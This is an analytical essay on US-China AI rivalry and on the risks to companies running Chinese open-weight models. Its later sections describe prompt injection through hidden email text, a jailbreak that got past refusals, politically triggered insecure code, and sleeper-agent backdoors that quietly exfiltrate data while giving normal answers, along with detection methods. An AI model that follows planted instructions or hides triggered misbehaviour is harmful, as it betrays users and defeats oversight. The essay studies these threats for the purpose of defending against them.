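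A state needs better AI than its rivals to gain military superiority, but to repress citizens who have no AI, it only needs AI that is good enough for the job. Amodei accepts this when he imagines several powers with equally strong AI, where none can defeat the others but each can crush dissent at home. An American lead would therefore do little for Chinese dissidents. A chip shortage might do more, because reading the messages of 1.4 billion people takes a great many chips, however good the model is.

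### How publication affects the state's position

A government that could keep a model secret, as in Amodei's military example, may still gain or lose when its developers publish it. Publishing could bring the developers money, users and free improvements, but it also gives rivals the same model.

Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, and it plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. Its published models have made it famous, which presumably helped increase its value, though investors were buying AI shares of all kinds. Still, $105 million is tiny beside the hundreds of billions that the largest American companies spend on AI. Chinese developers also can't freely buy the best chips, so each extra dollar gets them less computing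 power than it would get an American rival. If chips are the main constraint, the income from publishing models matters less.

Remler thinks wide use abroad "extends the party's reach". If Qwen became the usual model on phones and laptops, for example, Alibaba could favour some chipmakers over others by sharing or withholding the details they need to run it well. That would give Alibaba commercial influence, but it wouldn't improve the PLA's weapons. Foreign programmers' improvements to a published model could help the PLA more directly, although they are usually public too, so other armies can use them.

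A government seeking permanent superiority would have good reason to keep its best model secret. Once the weights are public, rivals can use the same model, and a rival with more chips can run more copies of it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. It could therefore run about nine copies of a published Chinese model for every one that China ran. American officials could also study the model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, to learn how far its developers had got.

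Publication matters somewhat to the contest between the two governments, though Amodei called it "irrelevant", because a published Chinese model is less dangerous to the United States than a secret one of the same strength. The comfort is limited, since Beijing could let companies publish good models while the army kept a better one. Publication also gives the model to governments that could not have built it themselves. Remler names Russia, Iran and North Korea, none of which has the chips to compete at the frontier.

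### Why chips are the bottleneck

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number, C, from the number of weights the model uses for each token, N, and the number of tokens it reads in training, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and reads 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a developer with 10,000 chips needs about 35 days, and one with 1,000 chips needs almost a year. The developer with 1,000 chips falls behind whether it waits or trains a smaller model on less text.

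Companies spend so much on chips because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. Amodei writes that more than a decade of evidence supports them. Each tenfold increase in computing power brings a roughly similar step in ability, so a developer with a tenth of the chips is about one step behind, not ten times worse. This helps explain how Chinese companies stay fairly close with far fewer chips.

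Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the advantage in chips because researchers can't run every experiment at once. On these figures, research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power.

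In the July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei went further and wrote that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". That is too strong, because scaling laws describe what more computing power achieves with similar methods, and a Chinese developer could find better ones. His narrower claim in January, that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, is easier to defend. Chinese developers themselves complain of a chip shortage. Early in 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said of the American developers' lead that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Remler, who quotes Tang, also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing power if it exported no advanced chips there.

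One way Chinese companies can still get American chips is smuggling, which Amodei calls rampant. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. If true, this supports Amodei's view that Chinese developers need American chips, but it also shows that the controls don't fully block access to them.

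The other way is to rent computing power in a data centre outside China. Amodei asked Washington to crack down on this too in his September essay, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya favours regulating computing power rather than software because chips are scarce and physically traceable, while anyone can copy software. Remote access weakens this argument, one of the main ones for controlling chips, because an inspector could account for every chip in a Malaysian data centre and still not know who was using them from Beijing.

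China's longer-term answer is to make its own chips. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026 with 744 billion weights, is compatible with Huawei's chips, meaning they can run the model. Training a model on them is harder, because training links thousands of chips together for weeks, while a finished model can serve customers from separate groups of machines. But when Huawei chips take over serving customers, the American chips they replace can be used for training.

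Ding warns that export controls may speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. If AI transforms national power within two or three years, as Amodei expects, the controls could delay Chinese chipmaking for the whole period that matters. If it takes a decade or more, China may have an advanced chip industry by then, partly because the controls forced it to build one.

State backing could also change how much computing power is needed. American companies compete with one another and divide the country's chips among them. Parrack considers the objection that Beijing could order Chinese companies to pool theirs in one project. A single Chinese effort would still have far fewer chips than the United States as a whole, but the gap between it and any one American company would be much smaller than nine to one. No private company could arrange this, so it is one of the clearest ways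 a government's help might make a model stronger.

### The distillation allegations

Distillation saves computing power because much of the necessary computation already went into training the stronger model. Amodei argues that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier but cannot help them match or surpass it. This makes sense for pure copying, since someone has to build the stronger model before anyone can train on its answers.

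The most detailed official accusation is AA26-251A, a joint advisory that three American security agencies issued on 8 September against six Chinese developers. CyberInsider reports the agencies' estimate that the companies had made millions of requests since late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens. The targets were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies listed which models each company targeted.

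The advisory also alleges that the companies hid their operation by spreading requests across the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, so that no single provider could see all of it. They also used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which get round the blocks on Chinese users and make requests hard to trace, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies matched the methods to a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems and described several that it did not yet include.

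Evidence of this kind can show that someone harvested answers in bulk, but it is weaker support for the agencies' larger claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. An American developer's records show which answers left its servers, but not what a company in Beijing did with them or how good its models would have been without them. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a few billion are a small fraction of the data. They could still matter a great deal, because developers use small sets of excellent examples late in training to teach a model to reason and use tools. They are also cheap, since five billion tokens would cost $250,000 at Fable's July price of $50 per million.

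The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's part than Amodei. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, they wrote that the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. Amodei had written in July that an authoritarian state "backed" the operations. In an April memo on the same subject, Kratsios accused mostly "China-based" actors, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed". A government can know about a practice without paying for it or ordering it. The difference matters for deciding whom to punish, but it matters less for the danger itself, since the PLA could use a better Chinese model whether or not officials had arranged the distillation.

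Kratsios makes a more specific accusation against Moonshot, that it trained Kimi K3 on the best answers from Claude Fable 5. The Decoder thinks K3's test results fit this. K3 did well on general tests and much worse at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Fable would contain few examples of advanced hacking for K3 to learn from. CAISI and its British counterpart switched off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that an ordinary customer could hardly have copied.

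K3's results would look much the same if Moonshot had put little effort into the model's hacking skills, so they don't establish that inference. Three weeks later, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained by having it practise, nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A Chinese developer can evidently build skills it could not easily have copied. GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws, so a company that keeps training its model after distillation can, in some fields, pass any limit distillation imposes.

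China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the accusation against Moonshot. Some Western critics object mainly to the accusers. Ding and Mishcon de Reya both find the complaint awkward coming from an industry accused of training on pirated books, and Ding cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle such a case. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the distillation happened. Ding's more relevant doubt is whether Chinese developers *depend* on distillation. He lists this among Anthropic's unproven assumptions, and the public evidence leaves it open.

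Stealing a model's weights would be worse than distilling it, because the thief would have the original rather than an imitation and would need no chips to train it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other countries can distil the models, steal the weights or copy the research behind them, and says that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. Theft could also undo Amodei's argument about chips, because China would then need chips only to run the stolen model, and some of those could be Chinese.

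### How far behind Chinese models are

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the abilities of American and Chinese models across hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model at the same time. This makes it possible to compare models that did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's scale, a gap of G points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

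10^(G/400)

If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was therefore six months behind.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. These are some of the scores, in percent:

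| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
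| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All four models score close to full marks in mathematics, so the test can't separate them. The widest gap is on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private so that developers can't train on it, by accident or on purpose, as they can with public tests. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Anyone who compared the countries on published scores alone would probably think China is closer than it is.

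Chinese developers moved quickly after June, releasing Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. At the end of October, Parrack still estimated that the United States led in research by a few months. Parrack considers that lead much less important than the American lead in computing power, which is several years.

Part of the argument for this is the American lead in computing power. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could put about nine times as many copies to work in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China spent half its computing power on research, the United States could match that amount and have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. That figure is for American companies matching China's research collectively: (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17. If four companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14. Either way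 the advantage is large, although it would shrink if smuggling or rented data centres gave China more computing power than estimated.

Measuring the gap in months has two weaknesses. First, if progress is speeding up, as Amodei says, models six months apart differ more in ability than they did a year earlier, so China could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. Second, CAISI can test only the models it can obtain, so the measured gap would leave out a secret military model, the possibility that worries Amodei most. A chip shortage would still limit such a model, which is one reason he emphasizes chips so much.

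### Whether this is an argument about safety

Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells its models to the American government, including for defence. The firm argues that Anthropic's real complaint must therefore be about capability in "the wrong state's hands", which may be right as American policy but "is not a safety argument".

The objection is right that this is a judgement about governments. No test of Kimi K3 could show that the PLA is a worse owner for it than the Pentagon, because that depends on what each government is likely to do and who could stop it. Amodei makes this judgement openly, arguing that democracies usually have laws and institutions that keep their armies from turning on their own citizens. But he also ranks democracies second on his list of possible abusers, since AI could let a few people get round those protections, and he ranks AI companies, including his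 own, fourth. He wants to ban democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. These limits make his position more than a preference for his own country, though a reader in India or Brazil might reasonably ask for more evidence that the limits would hold.

An autocratic government is not necessarily an aggressive one. How a state treats its own citizens is direct evidence of repression, but to judge the military danger we would need to know how willing it is to attack others, and Amodei says much less about this. Remler partly fills the gap when he writes that Beijing's claim to Taiwan requires the ability to deter or defeat American intervention. That is a specific reason for American concern, but Mishcon de Reya would point out that it is a matter of defence policy.

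A stronger reply is that a lead over China could give the United States time to make AI safer. In September Amodei proposed slowing the development of the most capable models so that researchers had time to understand and control them. A country that is barely ahead may not dare to slow down. Parrack argues that the United States can, because its advantage in chips would let it use some of its lead for safety work and still do research as fast as China. On this view, keeping chips from China helps to prevent accidents as well as conquest. The argument holds only if American companies use the time for safety, and Ding doubts that a large American lead would produce safer AI at all. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it.

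Within two days of the September essay, China's Commerce Ministry called it proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", Stan reports. The Global Times, a state newspaper, interviewed Chinese researchers for an article that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, and that this status raises its value and keeps out competitors. Both may be right about Anthropic's incentives, but a state newspaper has incentives too, and neither remark addresses what the PLA or the Ministry of State Security would do with a stronger model.

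Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, made a better point in the same article when he called Amodei's position contradictory. Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide will eventually require China's cooperation, but he also wants restrictions that would slow China down and "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, the period he considers most important.

The United States can seek a joint slowdown with China and keep its export controls without logical contradiction. Countries negotiating over weapons usually keep theirs until they have a treaty, and China has more reason to accept a slowdown if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated in November that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomed a new hotline for the two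 governments to report AI incidents.

As a negotiating position, though, Amodei's has the weakness Xiang describes. Washington can bargain with chip controls only if it is willing to relax them, and Amodei wants to keep them throughout the years that matter most. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a Lawfare article, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a pacing deal that binds both countries. Ding adds that tighter chip controls could make cooperation harder, especially if inspectors one day need to check compliance through the chips. The hotline requires much less of either side, since governments can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on who should be ahead.

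## What users take on when they run a Chinese model

A company that wants a cheap model to answer its customers needs to know how a Chinese developer, or officials pressuring that developer, could harm it. This concern is narrower than the balance of power between Washington and Beijing. Much of the answer depends on where the model runs.

### One model in three set-ups

Suppose an insurer in Ohio wants to use Kimi K3 to summarise claims, which contain medical records and bank details. It could send the claims to Moonshot's service, buy access to K3 from an American cloud company, or run the weights on its own machines.

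If an insurer uses Moonshot's service to summarize claims, Moonshot receives every claim and produces every summary. Chinese officials could demand the records, under the National Intelligence Law or through the power they have over any Chinese company. Moonshot could also replace the model overnight, or give one customer different answers from everyone else, and the insurer would struggle to notice. Moonshot could close the insurer's account at any time.

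Governments have mostly acted against DeepSeek's hosted service. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists several measures from 2025. Germany's federal data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app broke the law by sending users' data to China, and asked Apple and Google to stop offering the app. Italian regulators stopped the company from handling Italians' data, and Australia banned the app on government devices. None of these measures affected companies running DeepSeek's weights on their own hardware.

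If the insurer uses an American cloud company, its claims go to a business under American law. Moonshot can't see them or alter the cloud company's copy of the model. But the insurer relies on a host that may know little about the model. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler notes that Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. Microsoft now writes in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risk.

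When the insurer runs the model on its own machines, it decides which version to use and for how long. It also takes over jobs that a host would otherwise do, such as checking the software that loads the model. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software for running models, that could let a malicious settings file run an attacker's code. An attacker of any nationality could publish such a file alongside a model.

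| What Moonshot or Beijing could do | Moonshot's service | American cloud | Insurer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Every claim and summary | Nothing, unless the host shares it | Nothing, unless the model can send data out |
| Change | The model, its filters and its answers, at any time | Only versions the host chooses to install | Only versions the insurer chooses to install |
| Cut off | All access, at once | Future versions, and perhaps the host's licence | Future versions |

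According to Semafor, Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server. This distinction explains most of the differences in this table. Even the House committees partly agree. IANS reports that they concluded users' data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the model on American servers.

The argument is weaker for agents. The Atlantic Council writes that open models on a user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere", which is true of a model that only returns text. But if the insurer lets K3 send emails, search the web or operate other programs, the model can send data out, and its training affects whether it does. Owning the server still helps, because the owner can log those actions and block connections to unfamiliar addresses.

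Some warnings confuse where a model comes from with where it runs. Remler notes that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu (Z.ai), so Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of American code a day. That code reaches Z.ai only if Z.ai runs the server. If an American company runs the server, the worry is about what the model writes.

### Political slant

A copy on the insurer's machines keeps whatever its developer trained into it, and political slant is the best-documented example. For its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI asked them politically sensitive questions and measured how many of the Communist Party's talking points the answers matched. In November, CAISI gave an enlarged version of the test to Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. In Chinese, the model matched about 26% of the talking points, much like DeepSeek's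 R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English it matched 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic it showed little censorship. CAISI cautions against comparing these scores with those in the September report, because it added questions.

Remler writes that ideological alignment with the party is "deepening with every new model". But in English, Kimi K2 Thinking was less censored than the earlier R1-0528. It may still be more slanted than American models. In an April 2026 letter, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China cited federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated party-approved narratives far more often than comparable American ones.

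The difference between languages is a clue to the developer's purpose, since a developer would concentrate on Chinese to satisfy regulators at home and on English to persuade Americans. Kimi's scores fit the first purpose better. But foreign readers can still get slanted answers, including on subjects other than China. Remler cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

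How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Processing insurance claims rarely involves politically sensitive topics such as the status of Taiwan. The problem is bigger for a school that uses the model as a history tutor or a news site that uses it to summarise foreign news.

### Flaws in code

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying only a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for. The researchers combined types of organisation, such as a bank or a healthcare provider, with places and groups, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs, to make 121 versions of each task. They sent each version five times, for 30,250 requests in all, and ran the raw weights themselves so that no filter on DeepSeek's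 service could affect the results.

R1's answers contained severe security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is easy to misread. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, and nearly three-quarters of the Tibet answers still had no severe flaw.

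Each phrase got 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. If the answers were independent, chance would typically move that count by about six either way, so 20 extra is a lot. With 121 phrases tested, a few should stand out by luck, but the result is more convincing because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure. Another AI model graded the answers, and in a check of 85, its judgments about which were vulnerable matched a human's 91% of the time.

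In a less formal follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with an administrators' page that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws. When they then asked for a football fan club's site, the flaws were much milder.

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services to the US government, tested whether four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 write less secure code for American government users (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When told that it was working for a federal agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more security flaws. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also got worse, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude didn't get worse.

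The figure for Qwen is large enough to worry about, but the study has weaknesses. Booz Allen planned 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for flaws, mostly because models refused the tasks. If a model refused some kinds of task more than others, the code it did write isn't a fair sample. Booz Allen also writes that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows refusal rates from 8% to 80%. A rise of 5% could easily be noise.

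*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether naming an industry in the request changes how secure the code is, and found no consistent effect. The choice of model made more difference, with the share of flawed code ranging from 11.6% to 16.1% among models that answered normally. *SecDrift* didn't test political phrases, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's findings. But it suggests that most businesses should worry more about which model they choose than about how they describe themselves.

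Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong organisations are the most exposed to the flaws that CrowdStrike found, and they also have the most reason to fear Chinese hackers. An ordinary insurer is less exposed because it will seldom mention subjects such as Tibet to its coding assistant.

### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

A customer could email an insurer a claim that includes instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten claims to another address. A person wouldn't see the instructions, but an AI agent reading the email might follow them, because the model receives both instructions and documents as text. Security researchers call this hijacking, or prompt injection.

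Remler reports that CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found agents based on DeepSeek 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. The ratio is alarming, but it doesn't give the absolute rates, and twelve times one in a thousand would trouble a business much less than twelve times one in twenty.

Chinese models don't all share this weakness. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. Because developers can train their models to resist public attacks, CAISI also used a program that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

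CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters from Z.ai, which gave the American models an advantage. The comparison is fair as a measure of what customers get, because a company that downloads GLM-5.2 has to supply its own filters, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less well. The second test also used only one malicious task and one place to hide it.

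TechRepublic reports that a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. This mainly endangers people other than those running the model, but a company that puts such a model in a public chatbot could end up helping a fraudster under its own name.

### State intent or weak engineering

The state's role in the political slant is clear, since the slant follows from Chinese rules on what models may produce. The same rules probably explain some of the refusals. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so the refusals must have come from training. Booz Allen reported that Kimi K2.5 also refused such requests, on the grounds that the group was "banned in China".

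The insecure code is harder to attribute. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write it, and suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in others. R1 may have learned to associate the Uyghurs with something bad, and then written worse code for them. One of its answers supports this reading. Asked for payment software for a Tibetan bank, R1 produced code that wasn't valid PHP, the language requested, whereas a saboteur would want the program to work so that the bank would install it.

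Booz Allen's result for Qwen fits this explanation less well, because Chinese rules don't ban work for American agencies. Alibaba could have trained the behaviour in deliberately, or it could have come from hostility towards the US government in Qwen's training text. Kimi K2.5 showed no such effect, although its developer is subject to the same laws as Alibaba, so Beijing probably didn't order all developers to train this in. Booz Allen sells security services, so a group that doesn't should repeat the experiment.

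The models' vulnerability to hijacking seems to come from weak engineering rather than state ties. Of the best-known Chinese developers, Z.ai has the most documented ties to the state, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. If state ties caused the weakness, GLM-5.2 should have done worse than the others.

A government can exploit a flaw that it didn't plant. IANS reports that a July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required the use of DeepSeek, and that the House committees found some of the same model families in both military projects and major American companies. Chinese military hackers could therefore practise on models like the ones their targets run. Anyone else who downloads the weights could do the same, so the risk comes from publication as much as from the developer's nationality.

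### Hidden triggers

At worst, a developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular cue. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) summarises the best-known demonstration, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" that were helpful during testing but turned harmful when, for example, their instructions mentioned a certain year. Tests that didn't include the cue would miss the harmful behaviour.

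*SilentCall* (2026) applies the technique to an agent that can operate other programs. The researchers trained an open-weight model on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one carried a date in 2026 and ended with an extra command that sent data to an outsider. The model learned to send the data whenever it saw the date. It gave the user the same answer either way, so someone reading only the answers wouldn't notice.

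Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. When poisoned examples outnumbered normal ones, the model started leaking data regardless of the date, which would make the leak easier to catch. If the number is also what matters in much larger models, a few employees might be able to plant a trigger without their company's knowledge.

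Detection has improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that looks for triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. It caught 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a trigger. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers that chance to

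(0.1 × 5/41) / (0.1 × 5/41 + 0.9) ≈ 1.3%

The scanner may not work as well on the models under debate. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner did less well on triggers that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It may also miss a trigger if the designer trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it, as a competent intelligence agency presumably would.

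Other methods give only partial answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeated a hateful phrase whenever a request began with a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". The method found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour, so an investigator would have a useful clue but no proof. *BackFlush* (2026) warns that many older methods assume a trigger is a narrow set of words, and need a lot of computation as the number of possible words grows.

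Catching a trigger as it fires may be easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one ordinary case, the tests identified the right one more than 99% of the time. These were laboratory models with known triggers, so real ones would probably be harder to catch. For an agent like the one in *SilentCall*, the insurer may not need to understand the model at all, because a network that blocks unfamiliar addresses would stop the agent from sending stolen claims to them.

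It's not clear that anyone has found a deliberately planted trigger in a released Chinese model. CrowdStrike's findings about R1 come closest, but CrowdStrike doubts that anyone planted that behaviour. In Just Security, Remler argues for restrictions on Chinese models and says tests should check for backdoors, but he doesn't cite an actual case. The lack of a clear public case is weak evidence that the models are free of backdoors, because few people can search a model as large as K3 thoroughly and the House committees put some of their material in a classified annex.

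A spy would also have reasons to prefer the developer's own service, where the developer could target a single customer and remove the evidence afterwards. A trigger in published weights goes to everyone who downloads them, including American intelligence agencies, and researchers with better tools could find it in saved copies years later. If they did, foreign customers might abandon every Chinese model.

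### What inspection can establish

Defenders of open weights often say that anyone can inspect them. Because R1's weights were public, CrowdStrike could rule out filters on DeepSeek's servers and read the reasoning that came before the refusals. If a trigger scanner needs the weights, outsiders can't run it on a closed model, Chinese or American, unless the developer cooperates.

But inspecting the weights doesn't reveal what Moonshot trained K3 on. An inspector can try inputs and measure the model's internal activity, but has no list of the poisoned examples, if there were any. The insurer therefore can't be certain that K3 is safe. It can test K3 on its own kind of work, repeating each test because Booz Allen found that the same request could produce good code one time and bad code the next.

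Further training doesn't reliably remove hidden behaviour from a model either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety training can't be trusted to remove a trigger, although specialised methods have worked in some tests. Airbnb's customised Qwen could therefore keep behaviour that Airbnb doesn't know about.

The behaviour can pass to a model with an American base. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it showed most of the same biases, often more strongly. A buyer who checked only who made the original weights would have recorded this model as American.

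### How dependent American companies are

Downloading a model once doesn't make a company dependent on its developer. The industry letter that Microsoft published argues that open weights help customers avoid being "locked into a single provider". This is right about the copy a company already has, because the developer can't withdraw it.

Chinese models have become popular. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year. An earlier count put their share at 17.1% in the year to August 2025, although the two counts may use different methods. In their April letter, the committphairmen cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

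The committees' three case studies, which their report calls "illustrative, not exhaustive", show different degrees of dependence. Airbnb has put Qwen into a service that its guests and hosts use every day, so it would need to test any replacement carefully. But Airbnb owns the customer conversations it used to adapt Qwen and could use them to adapt another model.

DoorDash may have spent as little as $125,000 on its 25 families of Chinese models, because it counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. Replacing one of them might take six months, which is a real burden, but a company can plan for it.

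Anysphere depends more heavily on Chinese AI, because Cursor's main model is built on a Moonshot model. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* notes that the company disclosed this only after the release, so customers who had decided to avoid Chinese models could have been using one unknowingly.

TechRepublic recommends that companies record the source, version and file hash of every model they use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it can confirm that two files are identical. But further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so companies can't use hashes to tell that a renamed model descends from K3. Unless a developer like Anysphere discloses the base model, outsiders have to recognise it from its behaviour or from traces left in the product.

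K3's licence creates another kind of dependence, because large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The rule doesn't affect an insurer that runs K3 for its own staff, but it covers every large American cloud company that might host K3 for the insurer. Remler points out that the host's customers might never see the terms. Moonshot could ask for a share of the revenue, which would be ordinary business, or for information about how customers use the model, which would weaken the privacy advantage of an American host. Meta's Llama licence also limits some commercial uses, so restrictive licences aren't unique to Chinese models.

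The greatest risk for all these users is losing access to future versions. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that both the American and the Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. A decision by either government could therefore cut an American company off from the next Kimi and leave it behind competitors that use a better model.

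### The Huawei comparison

The House chairmen think the United States has been through this before with Chinese telecoms equipment and drones. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Congress's intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to replace it. The chairmen say that DJI's drones spread through police departments and farms in much the same way.

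American companies that use Chinese models most resemble the rural carriers in their reasons for buying. They choose these models because the models are good enough and cost less, and because there are few American alternatives. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. An official who tells companies to stop using Qwen has to say what to use instead, as officials did with the rural carriers.

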